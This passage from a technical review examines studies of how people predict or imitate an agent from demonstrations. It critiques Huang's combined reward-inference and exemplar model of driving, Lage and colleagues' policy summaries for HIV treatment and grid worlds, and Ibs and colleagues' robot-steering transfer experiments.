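The real car is moderate. The viewer sees it merge ahead in a wide gap and has to predict what it will do in a tight one. For simplicity, let $g_T$ be 1 for any two drives of the same manoeuvre type.

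The merge ahead rules out the defensive car and leaves the other two equally likely, so reward inference gives each manoeuvre a score of 0.5. The exemplar score is 1 for merging ahead and 0 for merging behind, because the only remembered merge was ahead and the model treats all merging environments as equally similar.

| Prediction for the tight gap | Ahead | Behind |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | 0.50 | 0.50 |
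| Exemplar score | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Smaller of the two, rescaled to add up to 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The combined model wrongly predicts a merge ahead with certainty. Participants tended to make this mistake after seeing only one of two opposite manoeuvres. Reward inference alone errs in the same direction, but much less. Two of the three candidates would merge behind in the tight gap, so before seeing the example the viewer would give that manoeuvre a probability of 0.67. The example lowers this to 0.50 under reward inference alone and to zero under the combined model.

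Now the viewer also sees the car merge behind in a tight gap. Only the moderate car fits both examples, so reward inference predicts the right manoeuvre for either gap with certainty. The exemplar score is 1 for both manoeuvres in both gaps, so it no longer excludes either one. The combined model therefore makes the same correct predictions as reward inference.

An observer who averaged the two scores would behave differently at both stages. After the first example, they would wrongly favour merging ahead, but with a probability of only 0.75. After the second, the exemplar score would be split evenly between the manoeuvres, so the average would give the correct one only 0.75. More examples in the same proportions wouldn't change this, even though the observer already knows which of the three cars it is.

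The example also shows that Huang's "conservative" viewer is conservative only about individual drives. They rule out a merge behind because they haven't seen one, and since the probabilities have to add up to 1, this makes them certain of a merge ahead. Suppose the viewer had started out almost sure that the car wasn't aggressive, so that after the first example reward inference gave merging ahead a probability of 0.01. The smaller scores would be 0.01 for merging ahead and 0 for merging behind. After rescaling, the combined model would still predict a merge ahead with certainty.

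If the viewer had been completely sure that the car wasn't aggressive, reward inference would give merging ahead a score of zero. Both of the smaller scores would then be zero, and the model would make no prediction. So the model can fail when the two strategies completely disagree, which is when an experimenter would most like to know what people do.

The participants rated each drive separately, so their ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, and a participant could give every option a low rating. It might therefore be better to compare the ratings with the smaller scores before any rescaling. Huang doesn't specify which scores she used.

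### The correlations with people's ratings

Huang averaged the participants' confidence ratings for each test drive within each group. She then measured how strongly these averages correlated with each model's scores.

| Model | Correlation with average ratings | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate inference, five versions | .34 to .40 | 12% to 16% |
| Exemplar model | .40 | 16% |
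| Combined model | .40 to .61 | 16% to 37% |

The range for the combined model presumably comes from pairing the exemplar score with each of the five versions of approximate inference. Huang concludes that participants relied on both ways of learning.

The best combined version fits clearly better than either of its parts, and extra parameters can't explain the improvement. Huang set $\tau$ and $\lambda$, which control how readily a viewer gives up on a candidate, before she looked at any ratings, and taking the minimum adds no parameters to fit.

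Two mediocre predictors often do better together than apart, even if people don't combine them in the way the model assumes. A simple average provides a useful yardstick. If two sets of scores each correlate with the ratings at .40 and are unrelated to each other, an equal-weight average of the two (after putting them on the same scale) correlates with the ratings at

$$\frac{0.40+0.40}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.57.$$

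If the two sets of scores are positively related, as they probably are because both reflect the same car's driving, the average does worse than this. At a correlation of 0.3, the figure falls to 0.50. The best combined version reaches 0.61, so the minimum may capture something that an average would miss. This is the best evidence for the model in these results, but it comes from only one of the five versions, and Huang does not report how well an average fitted.

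The weakest version of the combined model correlates at .40, no better than the exemplar model alone, so at least one way of adding reward inference to the remembered examples doesn't improve the correlation to two decimal places. All the correlations have p-values below $10^{-5}$, but these test only whether each correlation differs from zero, not whether .61 is reliably higher than .40.

### What the averages may hide

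The correlations describe groups, and a group's average can look like a combination of strategies that no one in the group uses. Suppose half the viewers in the merging example infer the car's objective and the other half expect another merge ahead. The group's average probability for merging ahead in the tight gap would be 0.75, the same as if each person had averaged the two strategies. If everyone used the combined model, it would be 1. Comparing individual answers would show whether people were certain or the group was split, but Huang reports only the fit to the averages.

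All the groups also rated the same drives. If the analysis includes all nine groups from the original and follow-up experiments, there are $9\times 6\times 4=216$ averages, each based on about 27 people, but only 24 different drives. Some drives may have looked more natural than others whatever examples people had seen. If so, a model that ignored the examples could still correlate well with the ratings. A useful check would be to predict one group's ratings from the other groups' ratings of the same drives, then measure how much each model adds to that baseline.

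The repeated drives also make the p-values too small, because the 216 averages aren't independent. An average of 27 ratings is still somewhat noisy, so even a perfect model would have a correlation below 1, though it isn't clear how far below.

A more serious weakness is that Huang built the model to reproduce a pattern she had already seen in the same data. She had noticed that people did badly when they had seen only the opposite manoeuvre type. She then made $g_T$ zero for drives of a different type, because she reasoned that people only realise a car can perform a manoeuvre once they have seen it do so. This made a better fit likely, although it did not guarantee how large the improvement would be.

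Testing the model on people who had played no part in its design would have been more convincing. The two groups from the follow-up on coverage could have provided a partial test. Huang and colleagues recruited them after noticing the pattern, and the combined model should gain less from remembered examples in these groups because the people in them had seen every manoeuvre at least once. If the fit had improved as much in these groups as in the others, something other than missing manoeuvres would have to explain the improvement. Huang and colleagues report only correlations for the pooled data and no test on held-out data.

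### A weak version of the exemplar model

The claim that people use both strategies depends on neither strategy explaining the ratings alone. But the exemplar model Huang tested is very simple. It treats a merge into a wide gap and a merge into a tight one as equally relevant to any new merge, because both environments belong to the same class. A person who predicts from examples would surely pay some attention to gap size.

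Suppose the similarity between a wide gap and a tight gap is 0.2 instead of 1, while two gaps of the same size have a similarity of 1. The viewer has seen the car merge ahead in a wide gap and behind in a tight one, and must predict how it will merge at another tight gap. The merge ahead now contributes 0.2 and the merge behind contributes 1, so the exemplar model predicts a merge behind with a probability of $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. For another wide gap, it predicts a merge ahead with the same probability. The viewer could therefore get both answers right here without inferring any objective.

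A finer measure of similarity might also have raised the exemplar model's correlation with the ratings well above .40. Huang and her colleagues picked the rules that defined the classes and manoeuvre types by hand. She suggests replacing these rules with automatic methods, such as grouping drives by their features or by homotopy class (two paths are in the same class if one can be bent into the other without crossing an obstacle). This would make the model easier to apply to other tasks, but an experimenter would still have to collect similarity judgements to learn which situations people find similar.

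The formula for $g_T$ is also odd. For two drives of the same manoeuvre type, Huang sets it equal to the Euclidean distance between them, so less similar drives get higher scores. If the viewer remembers one merge behind, and the test includes two more that are on average 2 and 10 units away from it, their scores are 2 and 10. A drive identical to the remembered one scores zero, the same as a drive of the opposite type.

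Huang clearly did not intend this, since she explains that people should find a drive more likely if it is close to one they have seen. She may have used a decreasing function of distance in the analysis and left it out of the text. If she used the formula as printed, the exemplar model's correlation of .40 is weak evidence about people who predict from similar cases.

The same error might have done less damage to the combined model, depending on how the two scores were scaled.

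### Why the scale of the scores matters

The minimum compares two scores directly, so their scale matters. Suppose the viewer has seen both manoeuvre types and is choosing between two merges behind, one leaving little room and one leaving plenty. Reward inference scores them 0.6 and 0.4, while the exemplar scores are 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying both exemplar scores by the same positive number doesn't change how the examples rank the drives, but it can change the combined model's prediction.

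| Exemplar scores multiplied by | Smaller score, little room | Smaller score, plenty of room | Predicted chance of little room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The combined model makes the same predictions as the exemplar model at the smallest scale and the same predictions as reward inference at the largest. The favoured drive changes at some scale in between.

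Showing an example more than once has a similar effect. The exemplar score is a sum over examples, so showing the same drive three times triples it. A viewer who uses deterministic elimination learns nothing about the weights from the second and third copies, so the reward scores stay the same. In the case above, the smaller scores become 0.6 and 0.4, and the viewer switches to the drive that looks less like the one they have seen three times. It seems unlikely that people react to repetition in this way.

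Multiplying the two scores would avoid the problem. Like the minimum, the product is low whenever either score is low, and zero whenever either is zero. Changing the units of one score multiplies every product by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The product gives the drive with little room a probability of 0.27 at every scale in the table. In the example with three candidate cars, it gives the same predictions as the minimum. Rescaling each set of scores to add up to 1 before taking the minimum would also help. Huang may have done this, although the printed formula doesn't include it.

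If Huang used the scores as printed, the exemplar score may often have been the larger one. The reward score can't exceed 1 under the approximate-inference formulas. The exemplar score is a sum of distances in a simulator where the two cars start 100 to 240 units apart, so two drives of the same type could easily differ by more than 1 unit on average. The minimum of the two scores would then equal the reward score for nearly every drive whose manoeuvre type the viewer had seen, and zero for every other drive. How closely a drive resembled a remembered one would hardly matter, as long as the viewer had seen that type of manoeuvre.

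With such a gate, the printed distance formula would make the exemplar model rank drives backwards within a manoeuvre type but would barely affect the combined model. Part of the gap between .40 and .61 could then come from the error. We cannot tell whether this happened without the scores.

The exemplar score also causes a problem when the viewer has seen no example from the relevant class, because $g_E$ is then zero for every example and all four drives in the test get a combined score of zero. This was common in the driving study. The group with the single example for an exact learner had seen at most one of the three tested classes, so at least four of the six tests, or 16 of the 24 drives, get a score of zero. Such a viewer doesn't know what the car will do, but the model scores every drive as it would a manoeuvre the viewer has good reason to rule out. An obvious fix is to fall back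 on reward inference when the viewer has seen no relevant example. People who have watched the car brake or overtake could then use what they learned about its caution to predict a merge.

### Learners who overlook a feature or change their minds slowly

The reward-inference part of the model may also be worse than it needs to be. Huang simulated viewers who differed from the assumed learner in which features they noticed or in how quickly they ruled out a candidate reward function. These simulations tested only reward inference, but they show that the wrong settings could easily have lowered the combined model's correlation with the ratings.

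In one set of simulations, the car's reward function had all five features, and the learner ignored either acceleration or turning. Huang always kept the features for distance to the other car, distance from the goal and departure from the starting speed, which she considered fundamental to driving. A learner counted as successful if they gave high probability to weights with the right trade-offs among the four features they noticed.

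Teaching was much less effective for these learners. Ignoring turning changed the best drive in half of the environments chosen as examples, and the manoeuvre type in 14% of them. Almost no sequence of examples could teach an exact learner, and approximate learners no longer always did best with the sequence designed for them.

A missing feature can also cause the mistake that Huang explains with remembered examples. Suppose merging ahead has a penalty of 3 points for getting close to the other car, and merging behind has a penalty of 5, with 1 for the delay and 4 for hard braking. The car merges ahead. A viewer who overlooks braking thinks the car chose getting close over a 1-point delay, and infers that the penalty for getting close is below 1. In the next environment, merging behind takes only gentle braking, which has a penalty of 0.5, and the other penalties stay the same. The car now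 merges behind, because the total penalty is 1.5 instead of 3. The viewer expects it to merge ahead again, because they still think getting close has a smaller penalty than the delay.

This viewer has used reward inference throughout, but an experimenter who saw only the wrong answer might conclude that the viewer was copying the remembered merge. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter could make the braking obvious, for example in a driving simulator that lets participants feel it. The mistake should become less common if people had overlooked the braking, but persist if they are expecting the same manoeuvre again.

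Huang also tried the reverse, in which the car ignored acceleration or turning and the learner considered all five features. Teaching worked as well as when the features matched, partly because Huang accepted any weight on the extra feature as correct, provided that the learner had the right trade-offs among the others. A passenger who wrongly believes that the car tries to avoid turning would count as a success, but might be surprised when it changes lanes for a small gain. Huang acknowledges that this measure may be too generous in practice.

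Changing $\tau$ and $\lambda$ by a factor of two also greatly changed how much the simulated learners learned from the teaching sequences. But even learners that discarded candidates faster learned nothing useful from random examples or from the single example chosen for an exact learner.

A factor of two is small compared with the gaps between the powers of ten that Huang and colleagues tried. Fitting $\tau$ or $\lambda$ to the ratings might have raised the correlations for approximate inference above .40, but it would also have required separate data to check the fit.

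Reward inference also assumes that the car always drives optimally for its objective. Huang points out that the method therefore can't be applied directly to policies trained by imitation or by trial and error, which may not be optimal for any objective. A viewer who relies on remembered drives only needs the car to behave somewhat consistently.

### Two other explanations for the need for coverage

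Hierarchical reasoning is Huang's name for predicting the manoeuvre type first and the exact drive second. As a formula,

$$P(\xi'\mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n,E')=P(c\mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n,E')\;P(\xi'\mid c,\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n,E'),$$

where $c$ is the manoeuvre type of $\xi'$. Remembered examples could determine the first factor and reward inference the second.

When viewers have seen only one type of manoeuvre, a hierarchical model in which they choose the manoeuvre by counting examples is very hard to distinguish from a combined model in which the exemplar score acts as a gate. In both, a viewer who has seen only merges ahead will expect another, and will use the car's apparent objective to judge how much room it will leave. The models can differ once the viewer has seen both manoeuvres. Suppose the car merges ahead in four wide gaps and behind in one tight gap, and the next gap is tight. In the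 hierarchical model, the viewer gives merging ahead a probability of 0.8. In the combined model, the gate is open for both manoeuvres, and the viewer knows that the car is moderate and expects it to merge behind.

Hierarchical reasoning doesn't have to involve counting, and Huang doesn't specify how people would choose the manoeuvre. If people chose it by reward inference among the types they had seen, the two models would again make almost the same predictions. The models would then differ in the mental process they describe, and confidence ratings alone probably couldn't show which one people use.

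Huang's other explanation was that people think the car's objective changes with the situation. A passenger might believe that the car is bold when merging and timid when another car is close behind. People could then learn little about merging from examples of braking, and would need to see the car in every class of environment. This could explain why learning in one class doesn't carry over to another.

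The combined model doesn't explain as well why one-sided examples are worse than none. A viewer who infers a separate objective for merging, and sees the car merge ahead once in a wide gap, would give each manoeuvre a probability of 0.5 in a tight gap, just like the reward-inference viewer with the three candidate cars. That is somewhat worse than the 0.67 they would have given the correct manoeuvre before the example, but far from near-certainty that the car will merge ahead again. To be that certain, the viewer would need to have started with a strong belief that any car willing to merge ahead once will always do so.

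The driving data could help test whether people think an agent's objective depends on the situation. Some participants saw no merging examples but did see the car brake, overtake or respond to a tailgater. If they thought the car had one objective, these examples should have improved their predictions about merging. If they thought it had a different objective for each kind of situation, or relied only on examples from the same class, their predictions should have been no better than those of people who had seen no informative examples.

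## Medical treatments, grid worlds and changed maps

In Huang's combined model, people use both strategies for every prediction. People might instead compare cases in some tasks and infer a reward in others. Two studies examined this with the same pair of models and reached different conclusions. Lage and colleagues asked people to predict the choices of a program that prescribes drugs and of an agent that moves around a coloured grid. Most people said they had compared cases when predicting the prescriptions. *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference from Demonstrations* (Ibs, Schäfer and Rothkopf, 2024) had people steer a robot themselves after watching it cross a map, and found little sign that anyone was comparing cases.

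### A model of reward inference

Both studies model reward inference with maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to learn the route preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Drivers don't always take the best route, so the algorithm makes better routes more probable without ruling out the others. If $f_\zeta$ lists the feature totals of a path $\zeta$, and $\theta$ is the agent's weights, then

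$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ adds up the numerators of all possible paths, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The algorithm looks for weights that give the predicted paths the same average feature totals as the observed ones. Many probability distributions over paths meet this condition. The algorithm picks the one with the highest entropy, which favours no path more than the condition requires. This choice leads to the formula above. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and adjusts them. If the predicted paths cross more mud than the observed ones, it raises the penalty for mud and tries again.

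Suppose the delivery robot can cross some mud or take 2 extra steps, and takes the detour on three trips out of four. With the penalty for a step fixed at 1 and the penalty for mud written as $m$, the model gives the detour a probability of $1/(1+e^{-(m-2)})$, which equals 0.75 when $m$ is about 3.1. On a map where the detour takes 10 extra steps, the same $m$ gives the detour a probability of about 0.001. Fixing the step penalty at 1 is an assumption that affects the predictions, because doubling both penalties would make the robot more consistent. If the robot had taken the detour on all four trips, no finite $m$ would match its behaviour exactly, and the fitted penalty would keep rising until the algorithm stopped. Lage and colleagues stopped it after at most 100 rounds.

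This observer infers a single set of weights, whereas the Bayesian observers in Huang's study consider many candidate sets. The taxi model uses a road map to determine where each action leads. For the drug task, Lage and colleagues had to build a table of transitions for the model by sorting blood-test results into 100 clusters. Their participants did not have this table.

### A model of comparison

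The imitation-learning model in both studies is a *Gaussian random field*, from Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty's *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*. It is designed to label a large collection of items when only a few labels are known. Here the items are states and the labels are actions.

The model links every pair of states, with a weight $v_{ij}$ that measures how similar they are. For a given action, a state in which the agent took that action has a score of 1, and a state in which the agent did something else has a score of 0. Every state with an unknown action gets the weighted average of the scores of the others:

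$$f_j=\frac{\sum_i v_{ij}f_i}{\sum_i v_{ij}}.$$

Since the unknown scores depend on each other, the model solves for all of them at once.

For example, suppose the blood tests of four patients change gradually from the first to the fourth. The agent gave the first patient a drug and the fourth nothing. The similarity is 1 between the first and second patients, 1 between the second and third, 0.25 between the third and fourth, and 0 for every other pair. The equations are then $f_2=(1+f_3)/2$ and $f_3=f_2/1.25$, which give the second patient a score of 0.83 and the third 0.67, so the model predicts the drug for both.

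An ordinary exemplar model would make a different prediction for the third patient. It compares new cases only with remembered ones, and the only remembered patient who resembles the third is the fourth, who got nothing. The random field links the third patient to the first through the second, even though nobody knows what the agent gave the second. Study participants could hardly reason this way about most of the states that the random field uses as links, because they never saw those states. The random field is therefore only a rough approximation of someone who looks up the closest example.

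### Picking examples for each kind of observer

Lage and colleagues use *summary* to mean a small set of examples chosen to convey an agent's policy. They built the summaries for each model with a different algorithm.

For maximum-entropy IRL they used SCOT, an algorithm that Brown and Niekum (2018) introduced in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. SCOT relies on the *behavioural equivalence class* of a policy, which is the set of all weights under which that policy is optimal:

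$$\mathrm{BEC}(\pi)=\{\,w : \pi \text{ is optimal for the reward } w^\top\phi\,\}.$$

Since many sets of weights produce the same behaviour, it is enough to teach an observer that the weights belong to this set.

Each choice the agent makes places a limit on the set. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ when it could have taken $b$, then

$$w^\top\bigl(\mu^{(s,a)}-\mu^{(s,b)}\bigr)\ge 0,$$

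where $\mu^{(s,a)}$ is the expected total of each feature if the agent takes $a$ and then follows its policy, with later steps discounted. This says only that $a$ must have been at least as good as $b$. When the robot takes a detour of 3 extra steps, it crosses one patch of mud fewer and takes 3 steps more. Ignoring the discount, the inequality becomes $m-3\ge 0$.

Suppose the robot's true mud penalty $m$ is 3.5, and the available maps have detours of every length from 1 to 20 extra steps. The robot takes the detour when it adds 3 steps or fewer and otherwise crosses the mud. Its crossing on the 4-step map shows that $m$ is at most 4, so its crossing on the 10-step map, which shows that $m$ is at most 10, adds no information. Of the 20 choices, only the 3-step detour and the crossing on the 4-step map are needed to limit $m$ to between 3 and 4. This range is the behavioural equivalence class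 of the robot's policy on these maps.

SCOT lists the limits that matter, then repeatedly picks the path that establishes the most limits still missing. In this case it would pick the 3-step and 4-step maps and stop. Brown and Niekum give an example with one grey cell and five white ones, where a single path is enough if it starts in the right corner. That path reveals exactly as much about the weights as the whole policy. A path from a different cell leaves it possible that grey and white have equal weights.

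Setting every weight to zero satisfies all these inequalities, because every action is then equally good. Brown and Niekum therefore exclude rewards that are the same in every state, and prove that all other weights in the set lead to behaviour as good as the teacher's.

The mud example is unusual because the same two maps would also be ideal for someone who compares maps by the length of the detour. In a task with many features, a few paths can determine the weights while passing through a small fraction of the states. An observer who compares cases will then find no close match for most of the other states.

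Lage and colleagues used a simpler procedure for observers who compare cases. The algorithm tries adding each remaining state, with the agent's action there, to the summary. For each trial addition, it recalculates the random field's predictions and counts the errors on all the unseen states. It keeps the addition that leaves the fewest errors, then repeats the process until the summary is full.

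SCOT often needs fewer examples than the summary has room for. Lage and colleagues filled any remaining space with random paths, so some examples in an IRL-based summary may not have been chosen to teach anything.

### Simulated observers usually needed a summary made for them

Lage and colleagues first tested the summaries on simulated observers in three tasks. In the grid world, an agent moves around 81 tiles of five colours, which are worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 points. The second uses a small Pac-Man board with one piece of food and one ghost. The third uses a medical simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent sees six blood measurements and decides whether to give each of two drugs.

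The simulated observers usually predicted best from summaries made for their own way of learning. There were two exceptions. On the Pac-Man board, the IRL observer predicted about as well from a summary made for the comparing observer. In the HIV task, the comparing observer predicted individual actions poorly from one of the IRL-based summaries, but the treatment policy it inferred was almost as good for the patient as the real one.

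With a matched summary, comparison gave more accurate predictions than IRL for HIV and Pac-Man. IRL did better in the grid world, which isn't surprising because the agent there was maximising a sum of tile rewards. The comparing observer had only the colours of the current tile and its neighbours, which didn't show whether a valuable tile lay three steps away.

For both the HIV task and the grid world, Lage and colleagues picked one summary of each type and nine test states to use in the human study. They chose test states on which the type of summary clearly affected the simulated observers' predictions. The table shows the proportion of correct predictions, first on all the states outside the summary and then on the nine test states.

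| Task | Simulated observer | Summary made for comparison | Summary made for IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Compares cases | .89, then .67 | .76, then .33 |
| HIV | Infers a reward | .44, then .33 | .91, then .78 |
| Grid world | Compares cases | .63, then .78 | .24, then .11 |
| Grid world | Infers a reward | .20, then .22 | .91, then 1.00 |

In the HIV task, the wrong summary lowered the comparing observer's accuracy by 13 percentage points across all states and by 34 on the test states. People who compare cases should therefore also show a larger difference on the test states than across all states.

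### Most people compared cases in the treatment task

Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person did one task with one type of summary, which made four groups of 35 to 39 people. Participants passed a quiz on the instructions, practised on three states and then predicted the agent's action in the nine test states, with the summary still on the screen. Finally, they described in their own words how they had decided.

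Participants in the HIV task saw each patient's blood test as six coloured bars. The researchers had disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements. Of the participants, 78% described comparing cases, typically by looking for the bar graph most like the new one. Only one person's answer suggested inferring a goal, as that person thought one treatment was meant to lower the middle bars.

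People who saw the summary made for comparison predicted 45% of the actions correctly, against 33% for those who saw the one made for IRL ($p<.001$). Guessing among the four possible actions would give 25%. The difference is about one more correct answer out of nine. Judging from the test statistic, a random person from the first group would outscore a random person from the second about 75% of the time, counting ties as half.

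This difference is better evidence of comparison than what people wrote. If they had inferred rewards the way the simulated IRL observer did, the summary made for IRL should have helped them most, with .78 correct instead of .33. Instead, they did worse with it. With that summary, people were as accurate as the simulated observer who compares cases, although two observers can get the same number right without agreeing on any answer. Lage and colleagues could have checked for agreement by comparing each person's answers, including the wrong ones, with each model's predictions.

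It is less clear whether that summary was better because its examples were chosen for comparison. Each group saw only one summary, and the two also looked different on the screen. The summary made for comparison had 12 separate cases. The one made for IRL had four sequences of three consecutive states, and a patient's consecutive blood tests probably look alike. With the IRL summary, people looking for a close match may have had fewer distinct cases to choose from.

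The task also gave people little chance to infer a reward. A doctor might guess that a treatment program is meant to reduce the amount of virus in the blood, but the labels were disguised, so participants couldn't tell which bar showed that amount. One participant complained of not knowing whether the bars were good or bad. Even someone who guessed the goal would have needed to know how each drug changes all six bars to predict the program's choice.

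### Goal inference went with high scores in the grid world

The grid-world participants were less consistent. According to Lage and colleagues, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described comparing cases, while the rest wrote answers too vague to classify. The type of summary made almost no difference to accuracy, as people predicted 38% of the actions correctly with the summary made for comparison and 37% with the one made for IRL. Guessing would give 20%. The paper reports .24 as a two-tailed p-value, but this matches a one-tailed test. The two-tailed value for the reported statistic and the full 75 participants is about .49.

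A mix of strategies in the group can't fully explain the small average difference. The simulations predicted large differences here in opposite directions for the two strategies, which could cancel out, but the people who reported inferring a goal also did no better with the summary made for IRL. What they wrote suggests that they had inferred a destination, as people do in Baker and colleagues' mazes, and had not tried to estimate five weights. Of these 20 people, 16 said that the agent was heading for blue squares or stopping on them, and only one mentioned ranking the colours. Anyone who notices that the agent stops on blue squares can infer that destination from either summary.

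People who reported inferring a goal got 66% of their predictions right, against 27% for those who reported comparing cases. This is the largest difference in the study, but it doesn't show that goal inference caused the higher scores. The researchers assigned the summaries, but participants chose their own strategies. The most attentive people may have been the most likely to notice the blue squares, and might have done well with any strategy. Participants also described their method after making their predictions, by which time those who had found a clear pattern had more to report.

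Judging by the averages for the whole task, the 44 or so people whose answers were too vague to classify also got about 27% right, and some of them admitted they had guessed. So people who said they compared cases did no better than people who couldn't say what they had done, and only those who named a goal did better. To find out whether the strategy itself matters, an experimenter could tell half the participants to look for the agent's goal and the other half to copy the most similar tile.

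The classification is also rough. One researcher sorted the answers and another checked them. The appendix marks 14 grid-world answers as comparison, but the accuracy figure covers only 11. The missing three may be the people who followed the general direction of the arrows. Several unclassified answers also look like comparison (one person "followed the behavior of the closest tile"), so the 15% is probably too low.

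The appendix also shows which summary each person saw, and the examples may have affected the strategy people used. Among people with a classifiable answer, 10 of the 18 who saw the summary made for comparison reported comparing cases, but only 4 of the 16 who saw the one made for IRL did. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance ($p\approx .09$ by Fisher's exact test). If it is real, the reason may be that watching an agent take several steps in a row makes people think about where it is going, whereas seeing isolated arrows leads them to copy the nearest one.

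Some participants used features that neither model had. They thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it paid attention only to colour. In the HIV task, some people matched the overall shape of the bar graph. This may be why people were less accurate than the simulated observers with matched summaries, and why the grid-world participants did better than the simulated observers with mismatched ones.

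### People steering a robot on a changed map

Ibs and colleagues wanted to find out when people switch between the two strategies. They expected people to imitate when the reward function has many features that are hard to work out from the examples, and to infer goals when the examples include too few similar situations. They added a transfer test, which Lage and colleagues did not have.

Seventeen people played a game in which a robot on a foreign planet has to collect a sample from a target area. The map has 35 cells. Entering an ordinary grey cell uses 1 unit of fuel, and entering other kinds of terrain uses between 1 and 20. Participants did not know how much fuel each terrain used or where the target was, but they saw five demonstrations in which a robot took the best route from different starting points. They then had to steer the robot to the target using as little fuel as possible.

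In each of the 32 trials, participants steered the robot first on the map used in the demonstrations, then on a transfer map where the terrain was arranged differently but each type carried the same penalty. The researchers chose starting points on the transfer map where the two models predicted different moves. They varied the number of terrain types and selected the demonstrations with the same two algorithms that Lage and colleagues used.

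They also measured how informative each set of demonstrations was. For IRL, they calculated what share of the limits on the behavioural equivalence class the demonstrations established. In the mud example, showing only the 3-step detour would establish one of the two limits, or 50%. For comparison with remembered examples, they counted the errors that the random field made on the other cells of the original map.

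On both maps, the participants and the IRL model made fewer suboptimal moves than the comparison model. The IRL model also generally assigned higher probability to the routes people took. On the transfer maps, the comparison model fitted better for only 19 of 224 routes, or about 8%. Sixteen of those 19 came from trials with more than seven features, which Ibs and colleagues take as a hint that people may imitate when a task has many features.

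The strength of this hint depends on how many of the 224 routes came from trials with many features, which the paper doesn't report. If half did, the comparison model fitted better for 14% of those routes and 3% of the rest. If five-sixths did, the two rates were about the same. It is also unclear where the 224 comes from, since 17 people doing 32 trials each would produce 544 transfer routes.

The comparison model can also fit better when the person didn't compare cases. More features make the costs harder to infer. A person who tries to infer them and gets one wrong may take a route that is unlikely under the IRL model, and the comparison model may then fit better by accident.

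The way fit was scored may have put the comparison model at a disadvantage. A Gaussian random field used this way classifies each cell but doesn't directly give a probability for each move, so the researchers converted its scores with a softmax, a formula that turns numbers into probabilities. The resulting probabilities depend heavily on the scale of the scores. If the favoured move has a score of 1 and the other three have 0, the softmax gives the favoured move a probability of only 0.48, so the model gets little credit even when the participant makes that move. Multiplying the scores by 5 would raise the probability to 0.98. However, the difference in suboptimal moves doesn't depend on the conversion, so this can't explain it.

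Ibs and colleagues tested only two models, and people could have done well in this game without inferring each cost. Grey cells were always among the lowest-cost cells. Someone who worked out the target and kept to grey cells wherever possible would often take a route that the IRL model also ranks highly. They would have inferred the goal, but would know only a rule of thumb about the costs. Maps on which the best route crosses unusual but low-cost terrain would distinguish this rule from reward inference.

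### Later work from the same laboratory

The 2024 study was a short conference paper. A later study from the same laboratory, *Gaze Reveals How Task Demands Shape Learning from Demonstrations* (Ibs, Tegtmeier and Rothkopf, 2026), tracked the eyes of 20 people in a similar game. People looked more at the parts of the demonstrations that would teach an ideal observer the most about the costs. With more types of terrain, they switched more often between the demonstrations and the map they had to cross. When the demonstrations were uninformative, they kept switching for longer, apparently in search of more information.

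These patterns suggest that people were looking for information about costs, but the instructions had told them to infer the costs, so the study can't show how many would have done so without being told. Someone looking for the most similar remembered cell would also go back and forth between a map and the demonstrations.

Ibs (2026) concludes in the abstract of her doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Strategies and Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, that people shift between model-based inference and "more approximate or biased inference strategies" as the task changes. She bases this on their choices and eye movements. Her claim is weaker than the one the 2024 study set out to test, because someone using an approximate strategy could still infer rewards, for example by estimating only the two most common penalties, without copying the robot's moves.

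### Why the two studies disagree

Ibs and colleagues contrast their result with what Lage and colleagues found in similar tasks. For the grid world, the contrast is smaller than this suggests, because more of Lage's participants reported inferring a goal than comparing cases, although most gave no clear answer. The HIV task is the outlier, and Ibs and colleagues did not test a similar task.

A likely reason is that people could foresee the effects of actions in the grids, and so plan on the agent's behalf, but could not do this in the HIV task. Lage and colleagues expected this difficulty before the study, so the explanation has more support than one proposed only after the results were known.

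In their discussion, they suggest that people fall back on comparison in unfamiliar domains. But the terrain in Ibs and colleagues' game was also new to everyone, and people still seem to have planned their routes. Unfamiliarity may matter mainly because people then don't know what the actions do or what the agent might want. An experimenter could separate these two effects by telling some participants in the HIV task which bar measures the virus and others how each drug affects the bars.

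Lage's two tasks had six blood measurements and five colours, so the number of features can't explain much of the difference between them. The number of features might still matter within a task, as the 16 routes in Ibs and colleagues' study suggest. Blood measurements also vary continuously, and a person has to weigh them all at once, whereas an agent in a grid enters one tile at a time.

The participants also had different tasks. Lage and colleagues asked them to predict what an agent would do, while Ibs and colleagues asked them to reach a target using little fuel. Someone who has to act will tend to plan a route, and the instructions had already told participants that the robot was saving fuel on its way to a target. They had to work out how much fuel the moves used and where the target was, but they already knew that the robot had an objective. A person who would copy the nearest arrow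 in a prediction task might never consider doing so here, because copying single moves can leave the robot wandering without reaching the target.

Finally, the studies measured strategy differently. Lage and colleagues relied mostly on what people said, but people may not know how they made a prediction or may describe it too vaguely to classify. Ibs and colleagues compared how well two models fitted each route. This method always produces an answer, even for someone who used neither strategy. Neither study used both measures on the same people, though Lage and colleagues had the data to do so because they recorded nine predictions from each participant and a description of how that person made them.

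## Choosing demonstrations for reward inference, and stating the reward outright

Lage and colleagues picked their examples with algorithms designed for ideal observers. Lee, Admoni and Simmons also assume that people infer rewards, but they looked for demonstrations that human learners can follow. In each of their studies, people watched a robot take a few routes across small grid maps and then gave its best route on new maps. The researchers told them which features affected the reward, so participants only had to work out the weights.

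### The most informative examples did not teach best

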